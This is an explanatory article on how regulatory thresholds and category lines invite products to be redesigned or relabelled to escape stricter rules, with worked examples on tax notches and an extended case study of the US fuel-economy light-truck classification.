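# Regulatory thresholds and the reclassification loophole: how products are built to fall outside the rules, from light trucks to AI models

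## What a threshold does to the products near it

Many laws apply only to products in a named category or above a stated size. A small shop may be exempt from value-added tax until its turnover passes a set figure. American fuel-economy law sets different standards for passenger cars and "light trucks", a class that includes pickups and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs). Some recent rules on artificial intelligence apply only once the computation used to train a model reaches a set amount. When treatment differs sharply across a threshold or category boundary, makers have a reason to redesign, rename or divide their products to qualify for the lighter rules. Moving a product into a more lightly regulated class by changing its design or label is called reclassification, and critics usually call the gap that allows it a loophole.

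Two kinds of rule create these lines. A threshold rule imposes duties once a measured quantity, such as weight or turnover, passes a stated number. A category rule imposes them according to a product's legal class, such as motorcycle or car, loan or share. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) draws nearly the same distinction for taxes, between lines in a quantity and lines in a characteristic. One law can contain both. The US Gas Guzzler Tax has a series of thresholds, rising in steps as a new car's rating drops below 22.4 miles per gallon. It is also a category rule, because it applies to cars but not to light trucks and SUVs. The maker of a car rated just below one of the steps can therefore reduce the tax by gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon, or avoid it by selling a vehicle that the law does not count as a car.

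### Why regulators draw lines

A threshold is easy to check. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares a police officer who may ticket everyone driving faster than fifty-five miles per hour, and nobody else, with an officer told only to ensure safe driving. The first officer needs only a speed reading, but the second has to use judgement, so drivers cannot know in advance how the officer will judge their driving. Lawyers call the first kind of instruction a rule and the second a standard.

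*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A lawmaker writing a rule works out once what counts as safe, while under a standard each driver has to guess and a court decides later, case by case. When a factory makes the same vehicle by the hundred thousand, settling the question once takes much less work, and the maker learns which duties apply before it tools the plant.

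A threshold also spares those who pose little risk. A tax office has to spend something on handling each firm, however little tax the firm pays. Slemrod cites work by Dhammika Dharmapala and colleagues showing that, with such fixed costs, the best available tax system can treat small firms differently. A safety agency with few inspectors can apply the same reasoning.

Thresholds also lead to fewer disputes. In Slemrod's example, every student can gain by contesting a mark out of 100, but only those near a boundary have reason to contest a letter grade. Those students will complain more vigorously, however. He also speculates that people may notice a line more readily than a smooth schedule. Smooth schedules are still workable, as Germany's income tax shows. Since 2004, its marginal rates have risen continuously over part of the income range.

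Category lines also let a law cover new products, whereas a list of products by name would soon be out of date. In *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015), Slemrod and Henrik Kleven explain that tax systems sort goods by observable characteristics to cope with goods that did not exist when the legislature wrote the law.

### The price of a proxy

Regulators can seldom measure the harm they care about, so their rules use a measurable proxy for it. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which uses age as a proxy to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it allows some forty-year-olds who drive badly. He adds that larger categories are more likely than small ones to be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

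In Schauer's account, this misfit is inherent in rules. A rule exists only when officials treat its generalisation as a reason for their decision even in cases where it leads to the wrong result. If they always decided by its purpose instead, it would be a rule of thumb. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, notes that he does not count over- and under-inclusive rules as defective; counterexamples only raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set, so a legislature that dislikes a crude line can write a finer one without giving up rules.

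The two errors differ in how easily officials can repair them. If a restaurant's sign reads "No dogs allowed", a waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few people will object. Using the same sign to turn away a bear widens the rule. Schauer observes that widening looks like the larger assertion of authority, although he warns that this depends on how one weighs mistaken uses of official power against mistaken failures to use it. Reclassification resembles the bear case. A maker whose harmful product falls outside a rule's wording is relying on officials' reluctance to stretch that wording, and courts and agencies often have good reasons for that reluctance.

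So far the misfit is an accident of how products are spread around the line, but Goodhart's law describes what happens once people respond to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control, and Goodhart (2006) later applied the idea to the euro area. The popular wording, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, came through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The closest to regulation is the adversarial form, in which people game the proxy on purpose. The damage depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law,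 with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. The law is very weak when the discrepancies are normally distributed. When they follow a power law and their extremes are more common than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top values of M. The model is very simple, but it suggests asking how large a gap a determined maker could open between any proxy and its goal. A maker has little room to do this with a vehicle's weight, but may have a great deal with its declared purpose.

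### Notches and gradual charges

A notch is a sudden jump in cost or duty at a threshold, so a tiny change in the product greatly changes its treatment. In a hypothetical from Shaviro (2010), a 10% income tax applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, and applies to all of their income. Someone on $99,999.99 who earns one more cent then owes $10,000. Real tax codes contain milder versions. In Slemrod's example of the US Saver's Credit, a married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate was 20%, so the extra dollar could cost them $600.

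The alternative to a threshold is a charge that grows with the quantity. Edward Fox and Jacob Goldin call this a sliding scale, in which small changes in circumstances lead to small changes in legal treatment (abstract posted by Caron, 2019). They also observe that sharp lines dominate tax law, especially where classification depends on something other than income.

Suppose exceeding a weight threshold costs a manufacturer $900 per vehicle, and removing weight costs $15 per kilogram. Bringing a vehicle that is x kilograms over the threshold down to it costs 15x dollars and saves $900, so the manufacturer comes out ahead whenever x is below 60. If the rule instead charged $5 for each kilogram over the threshold, removing a kilogram would still cost $15 but save only $5, so the manufacturer would have no financial reason to lighten any vehicle.

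| Weight over the line | Cost of slimming to the line | Saving under the $900 notch | Saving under the $5 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | $15 | $900 | $5 |
| 20 kg | $300 | $900 | $100 |
| 60 kg | $900 | $900 | $300 |
| 100 kg | $1,500 | $900 | $500 |

Under the notch, makers cut the weight of every design up to 60 kilograms over the line until it reaches the line (at exactly 60 they break even). Vehicles crowd at the line, which economists call bunching, and leave an empty stretch above it. This happens because the reward per kilogram removed falls with distance from the line, from $900 for a design one kilogram over to $45 for a design 20 kilograms over, and past 60 it is too small to justify the cut. Slemrod notes more generally that the implied price of a small change approaches infinity close to a notch.

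Products clustering at a threshold doesn't prove that the rule does good. Suppose that each kilogram above the line does $5 of harm, as the gradual charge assumes. The maker of a vehicle 20 kilograms over spends $300 to prevent $100 of harm, because doing so avoids a $900 bill. The maker of a vehicle 100 kilograms over pays the $900 and has no reason to remove any weight, since removing less than the full 100 kilograms saves nothing. Under the gradual charge, if it became possible to remove the first ten kilograms for $4 each, every overweight vehicle would get lighter. Slemrod describes the same uneven incentive in the Gas Guzzler Tax. Gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon saves about $800 on average for a car just short of a step, while there is little incentive to improve a car far from any step.

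This reasoning suggests that a gradual charge is better nearly everywhere, and Slemrod concludes that notches are inferior, ignoring administrative cost and salience. But many duties, unlike payments, cannot easily be scaled. American corporations with more than $10 million in assets, for example, must file a detailed schedule that reconciles their accounts with their taxable income, while smaller ones need not. It is unclear what filing 40% of that schedule would mean. Slemrod calls notches inevitable for features of this kind, and duties to register, test or report look much the same.

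### Four ways to respond

A manufacturer whose product falls on the wrong side of a threshold can comply or pay. If it would rather do neither, it has four other options.

Producers can redesign a product so that it falls into a category that is taxed less. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, a new kind of motorcycle appeared, with three wheels and long rear benches that seated up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars far more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck soon came on the market with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats behind the driver. Slemrod takes both examples from the economist Arnold Harberger. Slemrod and Kleven use the term "tax-driven product innovation" for goods that are worth making only because of where the tax line falls, and that may serve buyers worse than the cars they replace.

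A firm can relabel a worker as an independent contractor instead of an employee, or the money it raises as debt, whose interest it can deduct from taxable income, instead of equity. The work and the money may stay much the same. American tax law separates contractors from employees with a twenty-factor test, and Slemrod expects bunching once rulings make clear which combinations of factors fall on which side.

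One way to stay under a threshold is to split the product or transaction. In the part of Jerusalem that Slemrod describes, the 2010 property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres. Larger flats were charged 54.70 shekels on every square metre, including the first 120. He reports, only as an anecdote, that some people buy two adjoining flats, each below the limit, and knock down the wall between them.

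A maker can also *withdraw the product*. Suppose the maker of the vehicle that is 100 kilograms over the invented weight line earns $700 on each one. Making the vehicle lighter costs $1,500, and paying to stay over the line costs $900. The maker loses money either way, so it drops the model.

Redesign is mainly an option for products near the line, because its cost grows with the distance to be covered, but relabelling can also work for products far from it. If a $200 certificate could turn any vehicle into an exempt "delivery vehicle", it would cost the same for a model 500 kilograms over the line as for one 5 kilograms over, and all the heavier models could become exempt at once. Slemrod has proposed a similar ranking of responses to taxes, in which changes in timing come most easily, followed by changes in accounting and other forms of avoidance, and then changes in real behaviour such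 as work and saving. He considers much of the evidence broadly consistent with that order, though he says that no one has yet explained it satisfactorily.

### Avoidance, evasion and drift

A product can fall below a regulatory threshold through avoidance, evasion or drift, which call for quite different judgements. In avoidance, the maker lawfully designs the product so that the rule does not apply, for example by fitting thinner panels to make a vehicle lighter. In evasion, the maker misstates what the product is, for example by weighing the vehicle without its seats and reporting that figure. In drift, no one is aiming at the threshold. If aluminium gets cheaper and makers build lighter vehicles to improve fuel economy and handling, a rule meant for half the market might cover only a tenth of it after ten years. Schauer's account allows for drift even in a rule that fits its purpose perfectly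 when adopted, since circumstances may arise that its drafters could not have imagined.

Evasion, avoidance and drift need different remedies. The regulator needs inspectors and penalties to stop evasion, though the rule itself may be fine. Penalties don't work against avoidance because nobody has broken the rule, so the legislature has to redraw the line or live with it. Drift requires a new number in the rule, and accusing anyone of bad faith would be unfair and useless.

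Drift, avoidance and evasion are harder to tell apart than to define, partly because one maker may do several at once. Drift tends to move the whole range of products without clustering them at the threshold, so a cluster there suggests that some makers were aiming for it, though not whether they did so honestly. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found automakers adjusting fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment, and Slemrod classes local responses of that kind as avoidance. Yet in earlier work on the small brackets of the US income-tax table, he found taxpayers bunching in much the same way and interpreted it as a sign of evasion.

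## How the light truck became the American family car

In 1975, when Congress passed the first American fuel-economy law, light trucks made up 19.3% of the market for light-duty vehicles (cars, pickups, vans and SUVs). They now make up 64.7%. Both figures come from NHTSA (2025), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the law, to redraw the line between cars and trucks. Its executive summary gives the present share as 68%. The agency judged that most of today's light trucks cannot realistically drive off road and have little value for moving cargo. They mainly carry people, and they count as trucks because they pass one of a handful of tests that NHTSA first wrote in 1977.

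### Two fleets

After the price shocks of the Arab oil embargoes, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme, which sets a minimum average mileage for the new vehicles each maker produces in a model year. A maker can therefore sell a model that falls below the minimum if its more efficient models make up for it. The Act required separate standards for passenger automobiles and non-passenger automobiles, which are commonly called light trucks.

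The statute defines the truck class mostly by exclusion. A passenger automobile is one that NHTSA decides is "manufactured primarily for transporting not more than 10 individuals", and every other automobile, apart from work trucks, is non-passenger. Congress also excluded some vehicles capable of off-highway driving from the car class. To be excluded, such a vehicle needs a significant off-road feature other than four-wheel drive, plus either four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating (the maximum loaded weight the maker allows) above 6,000 pounds.

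In 1977 NHTSA interpreted "primarily" to mean "chiefly" rather than "substantially." Carrying people is a substantial function of almost every vehicle, including pickups, so the second reading would have left almost nothing in the truck class. The agency then used design as a proxy for purpose, giving as examples of truck features an open cargo bed, heavy-duty suspension, and more room for cargo than for passengers.

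The car standard began at 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1978 and reached 27.5 by 1985, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The average car sold in 1975 got about 13.5 mpg. Trucks got their own standard in 1979, set at 17.2 mpg for those with two-wheel drive. The truck standard rose to 20.7 mpg for model year 1996, and Congress then barred any increase until December 2001, according to *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks* in the US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook. When Parry, Fischer and Harrington wrote, the standards were still 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 for trucks, though NHTSA had already chosen 22.2 mpg for trucks of model year 2007. At 27.5 and 20.7 mpg, a truck fleet that just met its standard burned a third more fuel per mile than a car fleet that just met its own.

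Historians of the programme disagree about why light trucks got the easier standard. Giberson, in *Congress Didn't Intend to Create Suvs*, quotes a book by Daniel Sperling and Deborah Gordon, who attribute it to lobbying by Detroit at a time when businesses and farms were the main users of light trucks. The economist Paul Godek suspects protectionism. As the Wilson Quarterly's *Unsafe at Any Speed?* summarises his argument, Detroit faced little foreign competition in light trucks, so a Congress that cared more about jobs than about fuel had no reason to regulate them strictly. Both accounts could be true, since Detroit's lobbyists could have made the same argument about jobs.

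### The tests for a truck

The tests are in title 49, section 523.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the version current in July 2026, eCFR's *Non-passenger automobile* lists five functions and one off-highway test, and a vehicle needs to pass only one of the six. A manufacturer can therefore choose whichever is cheapest to meet for a given model.

Two of the functions apply to few family vehicles: carrying more than ten people, and providing temporary living quarters, as a camper van does. The third is carrying property on an open bed. A pickup qualifies regardless of what its owner carries, even if it has a full second row of seats and a short bed.

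The fourth function is providing more space for cargo than for passengers, as a cargo van does. The test applies to the vehicle as sold to its first retail buyer. If it is sold with a second row of seats, cargo space is measured with those seats installed, even if the maker describes them as optional. Without that clause, a maker could have called the back seat optional, measured the cargo space without it, and still sold nearly every vehicle with the seat installed.

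The fifth test, the flat floor, is now the furthest from its original purpose. The 1977 version covered vehicles whose seats could be removed, using the maker's own fittings or simple tools such as screwdrivers and wrenches, to leave a level floor from the forwardmost of those seats to the back. NHTSA had passenger vans in mind. It explained at the time that it considered such a van a truck not only because its seats came out, but also because it shared its chassis, springs and suspension with a cargo van that the buyer could have chosen instead. But the agency's test covered only the seats and the floor, so any vehicle with the right seats could pass, whatever its chassis. NHTSA now finds no passenger vans derived from cargo vans left in the light-duty fleet.

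In 2006 the agency narrowed the test to vehicles with at least three rows of seats, while allowing the seats to fold away instead of being removable. Minivans with folding seats could qualify under the new wording immediately, according to *Fuel Economy Standards for New Light Trucks*, and the older removable-seat version lapsed with model year 2012. As a result, a two-row SUV that fails every other test for a truck counts as a car, but it becomes a truck if the maker lengthens it to fit a third row that folds flat. Yet NHTSA concedes in its proposal that a third row suggests a vehicle meant for carrying many passengers.

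To pass the off-highway test, a vehicle must have four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating above 6,000 pounds, and it must also meet at least four of five clearance measures.

| Measure | Minimum | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | 28° | The steepest slope the front can meet without scraping |
| Breakover angle | 14° | How sharp a crest the vehicle can cross without scraping between its axles |
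| Departure angle | 20° | The same as the approach angle, at the rear |
| Running clearance | 20 cm | The height of the vehicle's underside |
| Axle clearance | 18 cm, front and rear | The height of the lowest part of each axle |

NHTSA chose the numbers after comparing vehicles used only on the highway with vehicles also driven off it. Ford and International Harvester told the agency that the five measures would separate the two kinds well enough, and in the 1970s that may have been right. The first half of the test has since become easier to meet, because NHTSA counts all-wheel drive, which many family cars now offer, as four-wheel drive. A tall two-row model can therefore be a truck with all-wheel drive and a car with front-wheel drive, though the two versions look identical. The weight alternative is even stranger in a law meant to save fuel, because a higher weight rating brings a vehicle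 closer to qualifying for the easier standard.

### What one label does to two averages

Economists call this design attribute basing. A regulator wants to reduce one thing, here fuel use, but bases the strictness of the standard on another attribute. *Cars or Trucks?* (Xing 2020) treats the car or truck label as such an attribute, one with only two values. The effect of switching a model's label depends on how CAFE computes an average.

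CAFE uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of vehicles by the fuel they would burn if each drove one mile. For n₁ vehicles at m₁ mpg and n₂ vehicles at m₂ mpg, the average is (n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂). Suppose a maker sells 100,000 cars at 29 mpg, 100,000 trucks at 20 mpg and 50,000 crossovers, which are shaped like SUVs but built on car platforms, at 24 mpg. If each vehicle drives one mile, the cars burn 3,448 gallons in total, the trucks 5,000 and the crossovers 2,083.

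If the crossovers count as cars, the car fleet has 150,000 vehicles burning 5,531 gallons, an average of 27.1 mpg, which misses the standard of 27.5. Without the crossovers, the truck fleet misses its standard too. If the crossovers count as trucks, both fleets pass.

| | Car fleet (standard 27.5) | Truck fleet (standard 20.7) | All vehicles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossovers counted as cars | 27.1, fails | 20.0, fails | 23.7 |
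| Crossovers counted as trucks | 29.0, passes | 21.2, passes | 23.7 |

Both averages go up because 24 mpg is below the car average and above the truck average. Reclassifying any other car in that range as a truck has the same effect. The last column stays the same because every vehicle burns as much fuel as before. To pass without reclassifying the crossovers, the maker would have had to raise the trucks from 20 to 20.7 mpg and the crossovers from 24 to about 24.9.

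The relabelling also lets the maker sell less efficient models and still comply. If the car and truck fleets each just meet their standards, all 250,000 vehicles together average 23.0 mpg with the crossovers counted as trucks, and 24.3 mpg with them counted as cars. Counting them as trucks therefore allows about 6% more fuel per mile. Similarly, the combined American average fell in the 1990s, even as cars and trucks each improved, because buyers were moving from cars to trucks.

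The fines, though, were small. From 1997 a maker paid $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon its fleet fell short. The failing maker above would owe $3.3 million on its car fleet and $3.85 million on its trucks, or $143 for each crossover. To save $143, a maker might raise the suspension or change the seat mountings, but it would be unlikely to design a new kind of vehicle. Makers that wanted to avoid any violation would have valued the truck label at more than $143. Congress has since cut the fines to zero, as National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) explains, but makers must still comply with the standard.

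### Vehicles built to the tests

Within a decade of the Act, General Motors was considering building its large station wagon as a light truck. In April 1984 it also announced that it would extend production of small cars into the autumn because large ones were selling unusually well. Henderson, in *The Economics of Fuel Economy Standards*, traces both decisions to CAFE, because the extra small cars would bring the car average back up and a wagon built as a truck would no longer pull it down. NHTSA blames the separate standards for cars and trucks for the near-disappearance of the American station wagon, and says that minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks, replaced it. It does not estimate how many wagons would have survived under a single standard.

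Chrysler used the old flat-floor test to classify the PT Cruiser as a light truck. The PT Cruiser was a tall family hatchback, very unlike a cargo van, and was derived from the Neon, a small car. It still qualified because its rear seats were easy to remove and the test ignored the chassis. At an official 22 mpg, it would have lowered Chrysler's car average. As a truck, it raised the truck average instead, like the crossovers in the example.

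In January 2004 Subaru confirmed that the redesigned Outback for model year 2005, both the wagon and the sedan, would qualify as a light truck under the clearance measures. According to a New York Times report copied to an online forum (The_Lizard, 2004, *USA news*), this was the first time a carmaker had planned to alter a sedan so that it could qualify as a truck. Subaru officials said the car met four of the five off-road measures, mostly because of 1.1 inches of extra ground clearance, according to a Reuters report relayed by Just Auto. The Times put the increase at about 1.5 inches. The old model's clearance was as low as 7.3 inches (18.5 centimetres), just short of the 20 centimetres the test requires.

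In a statement carried by The Auto Channel (2004), Subaru said it had changed the Outback primarily because customers wanted "more SUV-type features," not to get the light-truck label. It listed higher ground clearance, approach and departure angles suited to off-road driving, and dark-tinted rear side windows. In *Go Truck Yourself* (2004), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, accused the company of making small adjustments to exploit a loophole. WardsAuto, a trade publication, reported both sides and added that the new Outback looked at least as much like a truck as some of its competitors did.

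Both motives were probably at work. The new height was more than a centimetre above the 20-centimetre threshold, so Subaru did more than the rule required, and crossovers were selling well. But Subaru's car fleet had beaten its fuel-economy standard by only 0.1 mpg in 2003, the latest year for which figures were available, and a less efficient turbocharged Legacy was on the way. Demand also depended partly on the rules. The law allowed dark glass in the rear side windows of trucks but not cars, so some buyers who wanted an SUV feature wanted one they could get only on a vehicle classified as a truck.

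A manufacturer can also remove a large pickup from the light-truck average by raising its gross weight rating. The light-duty programme covers vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds, but between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds it covers only those that NHTSA counts as medium-duty passenger vehicles. The 2006 changes still left out most medium- and heavy-duty pickups and cargo vans. If a pickup is rated just below the limit, its maker can therefore strengthen the suspension and rate it slightly above 8,500 pounds.

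Classifying a model as a truck also exempts it from the Gas Guzzler Tax, and this exemption is worth most to makers of the least efficient vehicles. A maker can avoid a CAFE fine by selling more small cars, but the tax is charged on each inefficient car, whatever else the maker sells.

### The fleet of 2024

In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA tested these stories against a whole fleet. Manufacturers report only enough about each model to show that it qualifies as a truck, so they may give no clearance figures for a three-row SUV that passes the flat-floor test. The agency filled the gaps from owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets for model year 2024, and checked every model against every test. It then identified the vehicles that had four-wheel drive or met the weight threshold, and that also met exactly four of the five clearance measures.

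Of those vehicles, 98.9% fall short of the 28-degree approach angle, and the other 1.1% are all a single model. Two-thirds (66.2%) have an approach angle below the 20 degrees that the test requires at the rear, and some makers have gone as low as 14. A low nose reduces drag and saves fuel on the highway, but it makes the other clearances nearly useless off road because the front bumper reaches an obstacle first. Models meant for rough ground, such as the Jeep Wrangler, the Ford Bronco and the Land Rover Defender, have higher fronts.

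The 98.9% figure covers only vehicles that meet exactly four of the five measures. It excludes pickups, vehicles that meet all five, and vehicles that meet three or fewer but qualify another way, such as by having a third row, so it does not mean that 98.9% of light trucks are cars in disguise. It does show that when the rule lets makers miss one measure, they nearly all choose the same one. Streetsblog USA's *Why US Roads Are Full of SUVs and Trucks, Part I* (2026) describes luxury crossovers with weird front ends, designed so that in theory they could clear a massive boulder and count as off-road vehicles. According to NHTSA's figures, makers usually leave the nose low and raise the rest of the vehicle instead.

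NHTSA goes further and says that makers added the other clearances for the "sole purpose" of getting these vehicles into the truck fleet. The approach-angle data can't support so strong a claim. The approach angle is the hardest clearance to meet for any tall vehicle built on a car's platform with its engine ahead of the front wheels, whether or not its designers meant it to qualify as a truck under section 523.5. Buyers may also have wanted height for the view or for easy entry, and some of the remaining clearances could have followed from that. NHTSA's own account allows for this, since it says that consumers had come to prefer tall passenger vehicles, that these struggled to meet a car standard written before they were common, and that makers then used the clearance measures to reclassify them. If so, the truck class kept down the cost of meeting a demand that already existed.

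### How much of the shift the gap explains

Some of the rise from 19.3% to 64.7% is relabelling. When Subaru raised the Outback, every sale began to count as a truck instead of a car, even if the buyer would have been just as happy with the old version. The rise therefore overstates how much the vehicles Americans drive have changed. But an inch of clearance can't explain the spread of pickups and large SUVs, and for those vehicles the question is whether buyers would have chosen them anyway.

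Godek (1997), in *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"*, argues that CAFE drove buyers to trucks by making cars lighter. According to the Wilson Quarterly's account of his results, the light-truck share grew from under 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 1995, and CAFE caused about half of the increase. That implies a 1995 share of roughly 30% without CAFE. The extra trucks added about 300 pounds to average vehicle weight, erasing about three-quarters of the reduction that CAFE would otherwise have brought.

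Godek's estimate of one half compares CAFE with no CAFE at all and doesn't isolate the effect of the gap between the car and truck standards. A single standard for all vehicles would have constrained trucks as well as large cars, so compared with that alternative, the gap probably had a larger effect than he estimates. His estimate could also reflect other changes between 1980 and 1995. Petrol prices, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially through the 1980s, and Godek credits the fall with drawing buyers to heavier trucks.

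Fuel prices are also hard to separate from the standards because, as the Mackinac Center points out, regulators have raised CAFE standards only while petrol prices were rising. Expensive petrol sends buyers towards small cars just as a stricter car standard gives makers a reason to push trucks. The two effects partly cancel, so a simple comparison of years would make the standards seem to have little effect on truck sales. In the late 1980s and 1990s the bias ran the other way. Petrol stayed cheap and the gap between the car and truck standards hardly changed, so a study that ignored fuel prices would blame the gap for truck sales that cheap petrol had caused. The Mackinac Center argues that petrol prices drive what people buy, and therefore what makers build. That fits the timing of the 1990s boom, but cheap petrol doesn't explain why the boom was in trucks instead of large wagons.

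There is good evidence that buyers wanted size and power regardless of class. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, Knittel (2012) found that between 1980 and 2004 the average new passenger car gained 80% in horsepower and 12% in weight, while the average fuel economy of the new fleet rose by less than 6.5%. Light trucks gained 99% in horsepower and 26% in weight from 1984 to 2004, and their share of sales rose from roughly 20% in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. The truck classification can't explain why passenger cars also became so much more powerful. With the car standard flat, makers used better engines mostly to increase acceleration. The same demand would have raised truck sales somewhat even under a single standard.

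The Miami Herald stresses profit, saying that the loophole alone does not fully explain the SUV boom because SUVs and trucks earned more per vehicle than sedans. But part of that difference came from the CAFE gap itself. The article attributes sedans' thin margins to the smaller engines, lighter materials and design compromises needed to reach 27.5 mpg, costs that trucks avoided. Treating profit and CAFE as separate causes would therefore count some of the same effect twice. The rest of the difference reflects what buyers would pay, which depended on taste and cheap fuel.

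The 25% tariff on imported light trucks, which dates from the 1960s, could also have raised those margins by keeping foreign pickups out, which fits Godek's observation about weak foreign competition. But customs law has its own definitions of cars and trucks, and has generally treated passenger SUVs as cars. The tariff is therefore a poor explanation for the spread of crossovers, many of which come from Japanese makers, though it is a plausible reason for Detroit's attachment to the pickup.

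*The Effects of the Corporate Average Fuel Efficiency Standards* (Goldberg, 1996) suggests that loopholes did not undo the whole programme. CAFE also splits the car fleet into domestic and imported cars, and makers shifted models across that line too. Goldberg modelled how the standards worked through vehicle prices and running costs, and found that these shifts weakened CAFE but that it still cut fuel consumption as much as a 780% increase in the petrol tax would have.

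None of these estimates covers the years when trucks took over. NHTSA sees no clear yearly trend before its 2010 and 2012 rules, then a steady, sharp rise. In both rules it considered tightening the tests for what counts as a truck, but chose to wait and see whether manufacturers would redesign cars to get the lower target. Since model year 2011, the two fixed targets have been replaced by two curves, one for cars and one for trucks, which set each vehicle's target by its footprint (wheelbase multiplied by track width). The gap between the car and truck targets now varies with a vehicle's size, so Godek's estimate of one half can't simply be carried forward from 1995 to 2024. A substantial effect in the earlier period seems likely to me for crossovers and wagons near the line, but much less certain for full-size pickups, which would have been trucks under any definition.

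NHTSA says only that "multiple factors" likely contributed, including its own classification criteria, but it still used the finding as part of its case for weaker standards. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA's final version of the proposal, refers to removing "regulatory distortions". It narrows the truck class from model year 2030 and cuts the average that the whole fleet must reach in 2031 from 49.3 mpg to 34.9, according to the National Law Review. Some of the lower numbers result from reclassification, since moving crossovers back into the car fleet reverses the worked example and lowers both fleets' averages without any change to the vehicles. But the average for all vehicles together does not depend on how they are classified, so its fall comes from other decisions, mainly to base the standards on what petrol and diesel vehicles can achieve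 and to leave out electric ones. Road-safety campaigners agreed with the administration that the loophole had discouraged small cars, but they had spent years asking for higher standards for all vehicles and a truck class limited to work vehicles again, according to Streetsblog USA.

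## What happened when regulators moved or smoothed the line

NHTSA had been trying to fix the light-truck standard for twenty years before its 2026 rule. In 2006 it replaced the single mileage target for light trucks with targets based on vehicle size, and from model year 2011 it counted a large group of SUVs as cars. Neither change stopped makers from building crossovers that qualified as trucks, and the size-based targets gave them a new reason to pay attention to wheel spacing.

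### From steps to a curve

From model year 1996 through 2004, every maker's truck fleet had to average 20.7 mpg, whatever mix of trucks it sold. A maker could raise its average by building smaller, lighter trucks, which NHTSA worried were less safe for their occupants in a crash. The standard was also harder to meet for makers of full-size pickups than for makers of small ones.

In August 2005 NHTSA proposed to sort light trucks into six categories by footprint, each with its own fuel economy target. The following April, its *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* (2006) replaced the categories with a continuous curve that gives every footprint its own target. The agency reasoned that a curve gives makers less incentive to shrink vehicles, which would make them less safe, or to enlarge them, which would make them burn more fuel. Under categories, a maker can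 shrink a truck within its category to gain mileage while keeping the same target, or slightly enlarge a truck just below a boundary to get an easier target.

The curves now in use have four parameters, a to d:

target in mpg = 1 ÷ MIN[MAX(c × footprint + d, 1/a), 1/b]

The denominator is the fuel a vehicle may burn per mile. It rises in a straight line, by c for each extra square foot of footprint. The MAX and MIN flatten the line at its ends, which caps the target at a for small vehicles and keeps it from falling below b for large ones.

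A hypothetical example shows how the curve differs from steps. Suppose the curve allows 1 gallon per 100 miles plus 0.06 gallons per square foot of footprint. A truck with a footprint of 50 square feet may then burn 4 gallons per 100 miles, or 25 mpg. The stepped alternative has categories five square feet wide, each using the curve's target for its midpoint. A truck with a wheelbase of 110 inches and a track width of 65 inches has a footprint of 49.7 square feet, just under the boundary at 50.

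| Wheelbase added | Footprint (sq ft) | Target with steps | Target on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 26.0 mpg | 25.1 mpg |
| 1 inch | 50.1 | 24.1 mpg | 25.0 mpg |
| 4 inches | 51.5 | 24.1 mpg | 24.5 mpg |
| 10 inches | 54.2 | 24.1 mpg | 23.5 mpg |

A stepped standard lowers the target by 1.9 mpg for the first inch and leaves it unchanged for the next nine, while the curve lowers it by about 0.16 mpg for each inch.

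Suppose the truck burns 4.1 gallons per 100 miles (24.4 mpg), and each added square foot of footprint makes it burn another 0.03 gallons. It misses its target under both systems. With steps, it passes if its wheelbase grows by one inch, but on the curve it needs about ten inches, after which it gets 23.6 mpg against a target of 23.5. The truck stretched by ten inches complies even though it burns 3.3% more fuel than the original.

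The curve has made it more expensive to enlarge a truck to lower its target, but still possible. Few makers would add ten inches for that reason alone. However, the steps reward makers only for enlarging trucks near a boundary, while the curve gives a small reward for enlarging any truck on its sloping part, including one already being redesigned.

Japan has set fuel-economy targets by steps in weight instead of size. Weight is a worse attribute to reward, because a car a few kilograms below a step gets an easier target by becoming heavier, and a heavier car burns more fuel. With a size-based target, a maker can increase a car's footprint partly by moving the axles further apart under the same body.

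### The incentive to grow

Whether a smooth curve encourages larger vehicles depends on how its slope compares with the extra fuel that a larger vehicle needs. In the example, the curve allows 0.06 gallons for each added square foot and the truck burns only 0.03 more, so enlarging the truck makes compliance easier. If the truck burned 0.06 more, its size would make no difference to compliance, and if it burned 0.09 more, the maker would gain by shrinking it. A flat standard has a slope of zero, so every added square foot makes compliance harder. NHTSA set out to relieve this pressure to shrink vehicles.

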